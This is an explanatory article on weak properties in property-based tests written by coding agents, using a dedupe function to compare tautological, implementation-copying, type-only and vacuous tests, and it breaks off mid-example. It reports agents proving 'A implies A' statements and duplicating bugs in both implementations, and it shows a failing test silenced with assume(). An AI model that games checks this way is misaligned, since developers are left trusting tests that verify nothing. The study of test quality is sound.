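# Tautological and implementation-mirroring properties in agent-written tests

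## How a property-based test works and what makes one strong

In property-based testing, the tester writes a rule, called a property, that the code must obey on every valid input, and a tool checks the rule on many inputs that it generates. Coding agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files, now write such tests too. Some of their properties specify what the code should do, but others take the expected answer from the code they should check, or demand so little that almost any program would pass, for example only that the code returns a list or doesn't crash. In *Beyond Superficial Tests*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the undemanding kind "semantic triviality" and warn that it gives developers a false sense of security. Researchers have proposed several ways to score how much a property demands, and the main question is whether those scores can distinguish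 a specification from a copy of the code.

### From an example to a property

Most tests are example-based, meaning that the developer picks an input, works out the right output and asserts that the code returns it. *How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020) gives the example of testing a list-reversing function by asserting that reversing [1, 2, 3] returns [3, 2, 1]. This test specifies the exact output, but only for one list.

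David MacIver, who wrote the Python testing library Hypothesis, describes the weakness of this style in *In praise of property-based testing* (Increment, 2019). His example is a test named for the general claim that a project accepts users up to its collaborator limit. The test only adds three users, all with addresses at the same email domain, to a project with a limit of three. A failure would disprove the general claim, but a pass is weak evidence for it.

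A property-based test makes the general claim directly, but the tester no longer knows the input in advance, so she can't write down the expected output. Hughes tries to complete the line "reverse xs equals ..." and finds that only a second reverse function could go on the right-hand side. He instead checks that reversing a list twice gives back the original list, which doesn't require predicting the result of a single reversal. However, he points out that a "reverse" that returns its input unchanged would also pass. Much of the trouble with agent-written properties starts with the missing expected output, because a copy of the implementation is a convenient way to supply it.

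Property-based testing goes back to *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000), which introduced a tool of about 300 lines for the programming language Haskell. In QuickCheck, a property is an ordinary function that returns true or false, and the tool calls it on 100 random arguments. Hughes cites a Wikipedia count of more than 50 reimplementations in 36 languages by 2019. Hypothesis, which MacIver released in 2015, is now the leading property-based testing tool for Python, though only a minority of Python developers use it. *Property-based testing in Python* (de Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of more than 30,000 Python developers in which 4% mentioned Hypothesis and 53% mentioned the general test runner pytest.

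### A test for dedupe

For example, a small function called dedupe removes repeated elements from a list. According to its docstring, the description at the top of a Python function, the result contains each distinct element once, in order of first occurrence.

```python
def dedupe(xs):
    """Return each distinct element of xs once,
    in order of first occurrence."""
    seen = set()
    out = []
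    for x in xs:
        if x not in seen:
            seen.add(x)
            out.append(x)
    return out
```

A first Hypothesis test for it might look like this:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_dedupe(xs):
    ys = dedupe(xs)
    assert len(ys) == len(set(ys))   # no duplicates
    assert set(ys) == set(xs)        # same elements as the input
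```

*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) divides such a test into a generator and an oracle. The generator, here `st.lists(st.integers())`, produces the inputs, which are lists of integers that may be empty. Hypothesis users call the generator a strategy, and the `@given` line attaches it to the test. The oracle, here the two assertions, decides whether an output is acceptable.

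When the test runs, Hypothesis generates a list, executes the test body, and repeats this with new lists. By default, it tries 100 random inputs, according to its tutorial. It may stop early once it has tried every possible input. For example, a test over the integers from 0 to 19 runs 20 times. The test passes if no input makes an assertion fail. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) notes that this sampling cannot prove that no violation exists.

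Suppose someone deletes the line `seen.add(x)`. The set stays empty, every element looks new, and `dedupe` returns a copy of its input. Sooner or later Hypothesis draws a list with a repeated element, and the first assertion fails. That list may be long and full of irrelevant numbers, so Hypothesis shrinks it, meaning it searches for a simpler input that fails in the same way. Here it should end at or near `[0, 0]`, since the failure needs two equal elements and 0 is the simplest integer.

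MacIver and Donaldson explain that Hypothesis does this without a special routine for each type of data, by simplifying the sequence of random choices behind the input and generating the input again from the simpler sequence. The shrunk input can reveal a lot about the bug. When a test of a password-hashing library failed in one of MacIver's cases, shrinking reduced every parameter to its minimum except the hash length, which stopped at 513. The underlying code had a fixed buffer that failed for lengths above 512.

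Generated inputs also help when one agent writes both the code and its tests. *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026) observes that these inputs don't exist until run time, so nobody can fit the code to them in advance. An agent could make dedupe pass a handful of fixed examples by hard-coding the answers, but that wouldn't work on new random lists.

The generator also limits what the oracle can catch. The broken dedupe works correctly on any list without repeats, so a generator that never produced repeats would miss the bug, however good the assertions. Two numbers drawn uniformly from all 64-bit integers would in practice never coincide. Hughes found that two numbers coincided in about 3.3% of cases with QuickCheck's standard integer generator, and in 9.3% with a narrower generator of his own. In Hypothesis, the user chooses which inputs are possible and the library chooses how likely each one is,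 according to its *Domain and distribution*. The library sometimes copies part of an earlier input so that two places hold the same value. Real code has bugs that only repeated values expose. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a sorting function that has such a bug. It loses elements equal to its pivot, the element around which it splits the list.

### What a property accepts

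The test above passes on the correct dedupe, but how good it is depends on which other programs it would also pass. Li and colleagues, whose system PROBE strengthens weak properties, define this in terms of sets.

A behaviour is an input paired with the output a program gives for it, written (x, f(x)). Let S be the set of all correct behaviours, and let A be the set of behaviours that a property accepts. For dedupe, S contains ([3, 1, 3, 2], [3, 1, 2]) and no other pair with that input, because the docstring fully determines the output. A property is valid when S ⊆ A, which means it never rejects correct code. One valid property is stronger than another when its A is smaller. The strongest valid property has A = S, so it rejects every wrong behaviour.

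Joining properties with "and" can only help. The joint property accepts a behaviour only if each part accepts it, so its accepted set is the intersection of the separate ones. If every part is valid, then

S ⊆ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ ⊆ Aⱼ for each j from 1 to n.

The intersection still contains S and is no larger than any single Aⱼ. The two assertions for dedupe show this at work, and also where it runs out:

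| Program | "No duplicates" | "Same elements as the input" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns [] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Returns xs unchanged | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Returns the right elements in reverse order | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Follows the docstring | accepts | accepts | accepts |

Counting outputs for the single input [3, 1, 3, 2] makes the gap concrete. "No duplicates" admits infinitely many lists, among them [] and [7, 8, 9]. "Same elements" also admits infinitely many, since elements may repeat as often as they like. Together they admit exactly six, the orderings of 1, 2 and 3, of which one is right. With k distinct elements the number is k!, so for ten distinct elements the test would accept 3,628,800 different outputs. The missing piece is the second half of the docstring, and two more lines supply it:

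```python
    first = [xs.index(y) for y in ys]
    assert first == sorted(first)
```

`xs.index(y)` is the position where y first occurs in the input, and these positions must increase from one output element to the next. For lists of integers, the three assertions together accept exactly the behaviour the docstring describes, so A = S.

Experienced authors also leave such gaps, at least in teaching examples. The test on the front page of the Hypothesis documentation checks that a sorting function returns the same set of elements as the input, in ascending order. Sets ignore repetition, so a sort that turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2] passes. Naziri and colleagues check only the order in their introductory example, and note that a sort that drops elements would pass. Jing and colleagues compare the elements and their counts, which catches both errors.

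Hughes shows how much this matters with a binary search tree, a data structure that keeps keys in order. He planted a different bug in each of eight versions of the code and ran several kinds of property against them. Properties that checked only whether each operation returned a well-ordered tree missed five of the eight bugs. Code that always returned an empty tree would satisfy all of them. The most effective properties compared each operation with the same operation on a simple sorted list. Each of these model-based properties found every bug in its operation, after 5.8 random tests on average. Properties that related a result to the arguments of a single call needed an average of 77 tests, and properties that related the results of two calls needed 56. The exact figures shouldn't carry much weight, because they come from one small example with bugs Hughes chose himself. He also warns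 that in more complex cases the model may come to resemble the implementation "more than is healthy".

### Validity, strength and independence

That warning concerns something other than strength, and it helps to keep three questions about a property apart.

One requirement is that the property be valid, meaning that correct code always satisfies it. Hughes at first wrote that inserting two keys into a tree gives the same result in either order. The tool found a counterexample by inserting the same key twice with different values, where the later value rightly wins. For dedupe, the property "the output is shorter than the input" would likewise fail on the list [1], which has no duplicates to remove. Validity also depends on which inputs the generator may draw. The Hypothesis tutorial has a sorting test that passes on integers but fails on floating-point numbers, because these include "not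 a number", a special value with no defined place in an ordering. The tutorial excludes that value from the generator and leaves the code unchanged.

A valid property can still be weak. For dedupe, "the output is a list" is valid but nearly useless. Nobody can write out the set A for a sizeable function, so researchers estimate strength indirectly, for instance by making small changes to the code and counting how many make the test fail.

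Independence is the degree to which a property's expected behaviour comes from somewhere other than the code under test. Two properties that accept the same behaviours today can differ in independence, and so in which mistakes they would have caught. Suppose the tester pastes dedupe's loop into the test and asserts that the two results agree. Because the loop is correct, A equals S, and the pasted test is as valid and as strong as the three assertions taken from the docstring. But suppose the programmer had misread the task and kept the last occurrence of each element, which turns [3, 1, 3, 2] into [1, 3, 2]. The pasted test would pass because its loop would contain the same mistake, whereas the check on first positions would fail.

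A property-based test can legitimately compare the code with a second implementation. De Oliveira and colleagues classified 367 property-based tests from Python projects, and the most common category, at 29.97%, checked results against a trusted implementation. The Hypothesis tutorial does this when it tests a home-made sort against Python's built-in one. Such a test is more valuable the more independent the second implementation is of the first. Jing and colleagues require this independence in their benchmark, which gives agents a library with planted bugs and requires them to take the correct behaviour from its documentation. A test gets credit for a bug only if it fails on the buggy library and passes once that bug is removed, so a property derived from the faulty code gets no credit.

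A passing test doesn't settle any of the three questions. It shows only that one implementation's behaviours, on the inputs drawn, fell inside A. The rest of S may still lie outside A, and A may also contain any amount of wrong behaviour. The result is the same whether the tester took A from the docstring or from the code.

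## Properties that take the expected answer from the code under test

A mirroring property takes its expected value from the code under test. A tester can write one for dedupe by pasting its loop into the test, or by running all or part of the code again to get the expected value. These tests all look like checks of dedupe and pass on the current code, but they accept very different sets of programs.

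### Calling the function on both sides

A property is self-referential when it gets the expected value by calling the function under test, or a helper that the function depends on. The bluntest version calls dedupe twice on the same list:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_twice(xs):
    assert dedupe(xs) == dedupe(xs)
```

Every deterministic function that returns a list passes, whatever is in the list. If dedupe returned its input unchanged, or the empty list, or always [7, 8, 9], both calls would still give the same result. The accepted set A contains every possible output for every input, so the property is tautological in the strict sense. It can only reject programs that crash and programs whose two calls differ, for instance because the first call empties the input list. The property is equally tautological when the two calls are far apart, as in a test that starts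 with `expected = dedupe(xs)` and ends ten lines later with `assert dedupe(xs) == expected`.

Formal proofs can have the same defect. The September 2026 blog post *agentic testing* describes a trial in which agents implemented the compression format Zstd in Rust. The agents told to use the verification tool Verus often proved statements that amounted to "A implies A". One proof assumed that a, b and c each lay between 0 and a limit, and concluded the same about c, a and b.

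Trail of Bits' *Property-Based Testing*, a set of instructions that the security firm publishes for coding agents, warns against tautologies but makes an exception for f(x) == f(x), which it accepts as a real check of determinism when f isn't obviously pure. A pure function's result depends only on its arguments, and calling it has no side effects. The instructions' examples of where the check makes sense are hashing, anything that reads the clock, and code that serialises dictionaries or sets (turns them into text or bytes).

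Even there, comparing two calls can miss nondeterminism. Python randomises string hashes each time it starts, so a function that writes out a set of strings may order them differently from one run to the next. Two calls in the same process would normally agree, so the tester has to compare output from separate processes to catch the problem. The check is pointless for dedupe, because dedupe uses its set only for lookups and builds its output in list order.

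A technique's name doesn't show whether a test is empty in this way. Metamorphic relations, for example, are rules relating two runs of a program. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, illustrates them with the rule that running a leap-year function twice on the same year should give the same result. A function that returned "false" for every year would satisfy this rule.

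### Calling a shared helper

A self-referential property may borrow only part of the function. Suppose dedupe leaves the choice of elements to a private helper, and the test uses the helper too:

```python
def _kept(xs):
    """Positions of the elements to keep."""
    return [i for i, x in enumerate(xs) if x not in xs[:i]]

def dedupe(xs):
    return [xs[i] for i in _kept(xs)]

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
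def test_helper(xs):
    assert dedupe(xs) == [xs[i] for i in _kept(xs)]
```

This test accepts any program in which `dedupe` returns the elements at the positions that `_kept` lists, however `_kept` chooses them. If `_kept` never lists any positions, `dedupe` always returns `[]` and the test passes. If the programmer writes `xs[i+1:]` instead of `xs[:i]`, `dedupe` keeps the last occurrence of each element and the test still passes. The test does fail if the fault is in `dedupe`'s own line, for example if that line returns the elements in reverse. It also fails on some correct programs. If someone restores the original loop and deletes `_kept`, `dedupe` still works but the test crashes.

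Tests often share helpers with the code they test. This usually does little harm, but a broken helper can hide bugs. In Hughes's binary search tree example, two trees with the same contents can have different shapes, so he counts them as equivalent if `toList`, a helper from the tree code, turns them into the same list. If `toList` always returned the empty list, every property that compares two trees this way would pass. His model-based property for insertion would fail immediately, because it compares `toList` of the new tree with a list into which the test itself has inserted the key.

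The generator can also use the code under test. Hughes checks whether every tree can be built by insertions alone, but his generator builds its trees by insertion, so, as he notes, the check "can never fail" on them. He adds versions of the check for trees returned by the delete and union operations.

### Repeating the loop

A copied-logic property doesn't call the code under test to get the expected value. It contains the algorithm a second time:

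```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_copy(xs):
    seen, expected = set(), []
    for x in xs:
        if x not in seen:
            seen.add(x)
            expected.append(x)
    assert dedupe(xs) == expected
```

When a test computes its expected answer with a loop pasted from the code under test, a program can pass only if it returns what that loop returns, even if the loop is wrong. If the code wrongly keeps last occurrences, a test copied from it fails as soon as someone fixes the code, so the test is invalid.

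The table compares these tests on five programs, all of which use the helper version of dedupe. The last two columns differ only in which code the tester pasted.

| Program | Calls dedupe twice | Shares `_kept` | Pasted correct loop | Pasted last-occurrence loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the docstring | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Keeps last occurrences, fault in `_kept` | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts |
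| Returns xs unchanged, fault in `_kept` | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Reverses the result, fault in dedupe's own line | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Shuffles its result at random | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |

A pasted loop in effect records what the code did when it was pasted, which has some use because it catches accidental changes later. Older test generators such as EvoSuite and Randoop also assert whatever the code currently returns, and so assume that the code is correct, as *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out. The same paper cites an experiment in which fault detection fell from 25% to about 14% when language models generated tests from faulty code. The tests still caught some faults, so the models evidently didn't take every expectation from the code.

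Trail of Bits applies the word "tautology" to copied logic. Its example is `assert add(a, b) == a + b`, which it says "restates the implementation; no bug they share can fail it". It advises agents to choose a property that constrains the function without recomputing it. It also lists such tests among the ways a property test "asserts nothing", which goes too far, because an add that returned a − b would fail this test on almost any input. The test can't catch a mistake that its author copied along with the code.

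### Relations between calls and round trips

A test can call dedupe on both sides of an equation and still be a full specification:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()), st.integers())
def test_step(xs, x):
    assert dedupe([]) == []
    if x in xs:
        assert dedupe(xs + [x]) == dedupe(xs)
    else:
        assert dedupe(xs + [x]) == dedupe(xs) + [x]
```

Adding an element to the end of a list should change the result only if the element is new, and then the element should appear at the end of the result. This property and the result for the empty list determine the result for every list of one element, then of two, and so on. A deterministic program that handled the empty list correctly and satisfied the property on all inputs would therefore have to be correct. Hughes calls this inductive testing, credits the idea to Claessen, and gives two similar properties that together determine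 what the union of two trees must contain.

The version of dedupe that keeps last occurrences fails this test. Appending another 0 to [0, 1] should leave the result as [0, 1], but this version returns [1, 0]. The test catches the mistake even though it gets most of its expected values by calling dedupe, because the rule that connects the calls comes from the docstring. By contrast, `dedupe(xs) == dedupe(xs)` would hold for any pure function, whether or not it removes repeats.

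Relations of this sort need at least one fixed expected result. Without the line about the empty list, a program that put a 7 in front of every correct result would pass. Many useful relations are much weaker. `dedupe(dedupe(xs)) == dedupe(xs)` accepts a program that returns its input, one that always returns `[]`, and one that keeps last occurrences. It still isn't a tautology, because it rejects a dedupe that reverses its result.

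A round trip checks that decoding an encoded value gives back the original, or decode(encode(x)) == x. The expected value is x, which the generator produced, so the property doesn't mirror the code. Trail of Bits ranks round trips among the strongest properties, alongside comparison with a reference implementation. But a round trip also passes if the encoder and decoder both return their input unchanged, or if they share a misreading of the format, such as writing and reading the bits in the wrong order. A fixed encoded example from the format's documentation would usually expose a shared misreading, unless the example is symmetrical. *agentic testing* reports that agents in the Zstd trial often got the bit order wrong and missed it because their test data read the same in both directions.

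Some relations connect two parts of the same program. Naziri and colleagues show an agent-written test of the PostgreSQL function `nth_value`, which should return the value in the n-th row of a range. The test collects the same rows with another PostgreSQL function, `array_agg`, and takes the n-th element as the expected answer. This exposed a query for which `nth_value` returned nothing even though the range had a row. But if both functions had received their rows from the same faulty code, their results would have agreed.

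The agent's test of the Clang compiler has a safeguard against this. Clang has functions that round a memory address up or down, and these should give the same result at compile time and at run time. The test checks that they do and also calculates the expected position in Python. In the failing case, both positions were right, but the compile-time code read the wrong byte.

### Older versions and second implementations

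Comparison with an older version of the same function is harder to classify. Trail of Bits recommends comparing new code with a reference after an optimisation or a refactoring. If the task is to make dedupe faster without changing its results, the old version is the right standard. But the old version may misread the docstring in the same way as the new one, so the test can be independent evidence that the results didn't change without being evidence that they were ever correct.

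Testing against a simple model can raise a similar problem. Python dictionaries keep their keys in order of first insertion, so a tester could write `assert dedupe(xs) == list(dict.fromkeys(xs))`. This assertion checks the loop version of `dedupe` against separate, widely used code, but it repeats the implementation if the body of `dedupe` is itself `return list(dict.fromkeys(xs))`.

A reference implementation from a different project is less likely to share a mistake with the code under test. In a study by Naziri and colleagues, one of the agent's tests compared the text-replacement function of the ArangoDB database with Python's. The two functions differed on the empty string, for which ArangoDB returned null. ArangoDB's developers confirmed the bug and merged a fix the next day.

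It's less clear how much a second implementation helps when the same author writes both. F# for Fun and Profit's *Choosing properties in practice, part 2* generates Roman numerals with two completely different algorithms, one of which starts from tally marks and replaces five strokes with a V. A slip in one would probably not recur in the other. But if the author wrongly believed that four is always IIII, both could be wrong in the same way.

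Agents seem to have trouble deriving expected answers independently of the code under test. In *agentic testing*, one group of agents was told to use differential testing, which runs several implementations on the same inputs. They did something like this in 135 of 160 runs, but none wrote two full implementations. Where the comparison might have caught a bug, they "just did the same thing twice" and put the bug in both versions. Agents told to rederive risky results in a fresh context, without reusing helper functions, almost never started one.

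Mughal and Bilal rank references accordingly, with an independently developed implementation first, then comparison among existing implementations, and agreement among several programs by the same model last. They describe this ranking as a conceptual claim they haven't tested.

### The cronie test

The hardest case is a test that re-implements the program in full. cronie is a Unix program that runs jobs at times its users set in a file called a crontab, and a companion program, cronnext, lists when a job will run. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, an agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the crontab manual and a test that generates a crontab line, runs cronnext on it and compares the listed times with the model's.

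The test failed on the line `* * * * */2`, whose five fields stand for minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week. An asterisk means any value, and `/2` means every second one. According to the manual, this job should run on Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. The failing example covers the period from 01:46:40 UTC on Sunday 9 September 2001 to the following midnight. cronnext included that midnight in its list, although it falls on Monday.

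On a quick reading, the model looks like copied logic, since it computes everything that cronnext computes. Because code in the test calculates the expected times, Naziri and colleagues classify the oracle as a "contract", their term for checking one call against a condition on its outcome. They would give Dedupe's pasted loop the same label. The agent also had the opportunity to copy, since it could read cronie's source code while it worked.

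But if the agent had translated the scheduling code into Python, the translation would presumably have listed the Monday too, so the disagreement is good evidence that the agent followed the manual on this point. The agent may still have taken other parts of the model's 92 lines from the source, and the test would miss any fault in those parts.

Comparing cronie with another cron program might have been a less independent check than using the manual. The website crontab guru describes a different bug in Vixie cron, which has been the dominant version for decades. The IEEE 1003.1 standard has a rule for a field that is just an asterisk, but Vixie cron also applies it to fields that begin with one, such as `*/2`. cronie's schedule parsing is based on Vixie cron's and has the same bug, so a test comparing the two programs would not detect it.

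### Where the expected behaviour came from

The cronie model and the pasted loop take their expected behaviour from different sources, and there is a simple argument that this is the difference that matters.

A test exposes a mistake only by rejecting the mistaken output. If the tester took the expected behaviour from the code, the test contains the same mistake and always accepts that output. If she took it from the manual, the test misses the mistake only if the manual is wrong or if she misreads it in the same way as the programmer did, through coincidence or a common cause.

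This argument also applies when a test hard-codes the expected value instead of computing it. Suppose the tester runs the faulty dedupe on [3, 1, 3, 2], sees [1, 3, 2], and writes `assert dedupe([3, 1, 3, 2]) == [1, 3, 2]`. The expected value still comes entirely from the code. In a comment that *agentic testing* quotes, Yossi Kreinin argues that with fixed outputs, "you are quite likely to just encode the output of the code". The cronie test, by contrast, computes every expected time from rules in the manual.

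To apply the criterion, it helps to ask what the test would have contained if the code had been wrong. The pasted loop would have contained the same error. In the cronie example, the code actually was wrong, and the model was correct. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would cite to defend the test's verdict. One could cite a sentence in the manual for the cronie test, but only dedupe itself for the pasted loop.

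A docstring isn't independent of the code if an agent wrote it by summarising the faulty loop. The 92-line model could have its own bugs, and Mughal and Bilal accept that a defective specification can be a worse guide than a well-validated reference implementation.

The biggest practical difficulty is that a test often doesn't show where its expected answer came from. Mughal and Bilal classified the studies in their review by the source of each method's expected behaviour. In the main part of the review, two rounds of classification agreed on 40 of 48 studies, and the reviewers had full papers explaining the methods. Someone with only a test file has less information, so detecting copied answers requires separate methods.

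Sometimes the tester can avoid the question by working backwards from the answer. Hughes, who advises against replicating code in tests, does this for a lookup function by first inserting a key and then looking it up. For dedupe, the test can start from the correct output and add repeats to it:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers(), unique=True), st.data())
def test_built(distinct, data):
    xs = []
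    for i, d in enumerate(distinct):
        xs.append(d)
        xs += data.draw(st.lists(st.sampled_from(distinct[:i+1])))
    assert dedupe(xs) == distinct
```

After each new element, the test inserts any number of elements that have already appeared, so the right answer is `distinct` by construction. The test can generate every list of integers, which avoids a problem Hughes warns about, that tests of this kind may cover only special cases. The property is therefore as strong as the pasted loop, but it contains no code for removing repeats.

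### The case of addition

One objection is that some functions have no specification shorter than their code. For example, `a + b` is the natural way to write the requirement that an add function returns the sum of its inputs. Consensys Diligence's *Writing Properties* (2021) turns the sentence "The result is the sum of the inputs" into the condition `$result == a + b` and attaches it to an add function with a deliberate bug. The same condition counts as a tautology under Trail of Bits' advice.

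*An introduction to property-based testing* says that using `+` to test `add` is using "one implementation to test another". This is acceptable in some cases but generally a bad idea, it says, because the tester then has two implementations to maintain. It recommends testing the properties of addition instead.

Writing properties that only a correct addition function satisfies is harder than it sounds. Course slides from Princeton University illustrate this with a character from F# for Fun and Profit's *The Enterprise Developer from Hell* (2014), a programmer who maliciously complies with whatever the tests require. One property is that adding 1 twice gives the same result as adding 2, but a function that returns x − y also satisfies it. Requiring that the order of the arguments doesn't matter rules out subtraction, but a function that always returns 0 satisfies both properties. The slides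 then look for a case with a known answer, and add(x, 0) == x is an obvious choice.

A function that returns 0 when both numbers are greater than 2, and the right sum otherwise, still passes all three properties. Requiring that add(x, y + 1) == add(x, y) + 1 for all integers would close this gap, but that defines addition by counting and uses + to do so. The test could instead draw a and a total s, and assert that add(a, s − a) == s, but this only replaces + with subtraction, which is hardly more independent.

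The objection is right that `a + b` is the best specification of add, but not every test with that line is a copy of the code. MiniTorch's *Property Testing*, from a teaching library for machine learning, contains the assertion `my_add(a, b) == a + b` with a comment that it compares the function with the "slow system add". The function under test is meant to be a "super-efficient specialized" add, so its code could go wrong in ways that Python's `+` would not.

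The source of a test's expected value matters even for a function as simple as `add`. Suppose the programmer wrote `return a - b` by mistake. A tester who copied the body would write `add(a, b) == a - b`, which would pass, while a tester who worked from the requirement would write `add(a, b) == a + b`, which would fail. If the body is already `return a + b`, both testers write the same test, and it catches the same later changes. For functions this short, a match between the test and the body is therefore poor evidence of copying.

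## Properties that check only types, crashes or no inputs at all

A test can check almost nothing even if it doesn't copy the code. Some tests only call the function, others check only the type or length of the result, and others contain a good assertion that never runs. Badly broken versions of dedupe can pass all of these tests.

### Tests that only call the function

The simplest near-empty test has no assertion:

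```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_runs(xs):
    dedupe(xs)
```

The test fails if `dedupe` raises an exception and passes otherwise, so a `dedupe` that always returns `None` passes. It can also catch very slow code, because Hypothesis by default fails any test case that takes longer than 200 milliseconds. According to Hypothesis' *API Reference*, this limit is off by default on continuous-integration servers, which run a project's tests automatically after each change.

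Coding agents write tests like this, and so does Hypothesis' ghostwriter, a more conventional tool that fills in test templates after inspecting a function's name, arguments and docstring. According to Hypothesis' *Integrations Reference*, the ghostwriter first looks for pairs of functions that might form a round trip, then for functions that combine two values, as multiplication does, and for functions on numerical arrays. For any other function, including dedupe, it writes a test that valid input causes no unexpected error.

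The documentation shows the test that the ghostwriter generates for `re.compile`, the Python function that parses regular expressions. The user has listed `re.error` as an acceptable exception, because `re.compile` should raise it for a malformed pattern. The test calls `re.compile` and discards the input with `reject()` if `re.error` occurs. Any other exception makes the test fail. The generator for the pattern is a placeholder that produces no values, so the user has to replace it, for example with a generator of random text.

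This test would fail if `re.compile` raised `re.error` for every pattern, because Hypothesis would find no usable input and stop with an error. But if `re.compile` wrongly rejected only some valid patterns, the test would discard those patterns and pass.

Hypothesis presents ghostwritten tests as a starting point, to which users add their own invariants. The ghostwriter's no-crash tests don't treat the code's current behaviour as correct, so they can't contain a mistake copied from it. But if nobody adds invariants, these tests check only that the code doesn't crash.

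For some code, not crashing is a real requirement. A program that decodes untrusted files should either return a result or raise a documented error for every possible sequence of bytes, because an attacker can choose the input and one unexpected exception may stop a service. Agents Playbook's *Property-Based & Fuzz Testing Pattern*, a guide for coding agents, recommends feeding adversarial bytes to parsing and cryptographic code. Such a test should count the documented error as a pass, since it is a correct response to bad input, instead of discarding the input as the ghostwriter does.

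Even for a file decoder, a no-crash test misses a lot. A decoder that returned an empty result for every file would pass, and so would one that accepted damaged files without reporting an error. In C, reading past the end of a buffer often doesn't crash the program, unless the tester compiles it with a tool such as AddressSanitizer that detects the bad access. Random bytes may also never reach the code that contains the bugs. If a format starts with a fixed four-byte signature, uniformly random bytes match it about once in 4.3 billion attempts, and the decoder rejects all other inputs immediately. The tester would do better to generate valid files and then damage them.

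### Checks of type and length

A slightly more demanding test looks at the result but not at its contents:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_shape(xs):
    ys = dedupe(xs)
    assert ys is not None
    assert isinstance(ys, list)
    assert len(ys) <= len(xs)
```

The first assertion is redundant, since `None` isn't a list. The other two reject a dedupe that returns `None` or adds elements, but they accept one that always returns `[]` or one that returns its input unchanged. For the input `[3, 1, 3, 2]`, they accept any list of up to four elements. There are 121 such lists even if the elements can only be 1, 2 or 3, and only one of them is correct.

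Such a test can catch some bugs. If someone deletes the line `return out`, `dedupe` returns `None` and the test fails. Many other small changes also cause crashes or results of the wrong type. But a type checker can find some of these errors without running the code, and Haskell's compiler would reject a function that returned the wrong type.

Some length checks are much stronger than others. `len(ys) == len(set(xs))` rejects an empty list or an unchanged input whenever that output is wrong, but a program that returned the right number of zeros would still pass.

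Trail of Bits gives coding agents a ranking of properties from weakest to strongest: no crash, type preservation, invariant, idempotence, and round trip or "oracle" (comparison with a reference implementation). An invariant is something a transformation leaves unchanged, such as the set of elements in a list. A function is idempotent if applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once.

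The ranking puts idempotence above type and invariant checks, but a function that returns its input unchanged passes an idempotence check. The table compares five tests on four wrong versions of dedupe.

| Program | Only calls dedupe | List no longer than xs | Same elements | No duplicates | Idempotence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns None | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |
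| Always returns [] | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Returns xs unchanged | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Returns the right elements in reverse order | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Idempotence accepts three of the four programs, including the one that returns `None`, which a type check would reject. It rejects the one that reverses the result, which the other tests accept. Idempotence is therefore neither stronger nor weaker than the type check or the invariant, because each rejects something the other accepts. In general, only the bottom of the ranking is fixed. Any test that calls `dedupe` on the same inputs and lets exceptions through is at least as strong as the test without assertions, because it also fails when `dedupe` crashes.

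This matters for agents that follow the ranking literally. One published copy of the Trail of Bits instructions lists deduplication among the uses of idempotence, and an agent that tested only idempotence would accept a dedupe function that returns its input unchanged. A test that combines the properties rejects all four programs in the table, but it still accepts a dedupe function that sorts the distinct elements, turning [3, 1, 3, 2] into [1, 2, 3].

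The ranking is more useful as a reminder to keep looking for a stronger property. Trail of Bits tells agents to assert the strongest property the code supports, and says a no-crash check alone rarely justifies adding a property-testing library. If an agent can't find anything stronger, it should first see whether rearranging the code slightly would help, for instance by separating a calculation from the file reads and writes around it. Otherwise, it should report that the code is a poor candidate for property-based testing.

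### Good assertions that never run

A test can also contain a strong assertion and never use it. A vacuous run is a passing run in which the assertion ran on no input, or on hardly any. One cause is an assertion inside a branch:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_branch(xs):
    ys = dedupe(xs)
    if len(ys) < len(xs):
        assert len(ys) == len(set(ys))
```

This test is meant to check that if dedupe removes anything, it removes every duplicate. With a correct dedupe, the assertion runs whenever the list contains a repeat. But if dedupe returns its input unchanged, the two lengths are always equal, so the assertion never runs and the test passes despite the bug.

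Conditions on the input are safer, but they can be wrong too. *Property test assumptions*, from the documentation of the Kotlin testing library Kotest, gives an example test that, when two strings differ, checks that their edit distance is greater than zero. The documentation warns that in a more complicated test, a bug in the condition could easily filter out every input.

Hypothesis offers `assume()` for this purpose. If the condition is false, `assume()` stops the test case and Hypothesis generates another input. The discarded input doesn't count towards the usual 100, so a condition that rejects half of all inputs leads to about 200 runs, according to the Hypothesis documentation. With an `if` or an early return, an input that skips the assertion counts as a pass and isn't replaced. An older version of the documentation, from when the default was 200 inputs, gives an example in which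 150 are unsuitable. Returning early on those would leave only 50 real checks.

However, `assume()` can discard exactly the inputs that matter. Suppose a test fails on lists with repeats, and someone silences it by adding one line:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_assumed(xs):
    assume(len(xs) == len(set(xs)))
    ys = dedupe(xs)
    assert len(ys) == len(set(ys))
    assert set(ys) == set(xs)
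```

Both assertions now run on 100 lists, none of which contains a repeat. A dedupe that returns its input unchanged passes.

A generator that seldom or never repeats a value, such as one set to `unique=True`, has the same effect without any filter. If a test draws five numbers independently and uniformly from 1 to 1,000,000, only about one list in 100,000 contains a repeat, so a run of 100 lists would usually have none. With numbers from 1 to 10, about 70% of the lists would contain one. Hypothesis doesn't draw integers uniformly, but an agent that writes its own generator might.

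The last mechanism lets the assertion run but ignores the outcome:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_swallowed(xs):
    try:
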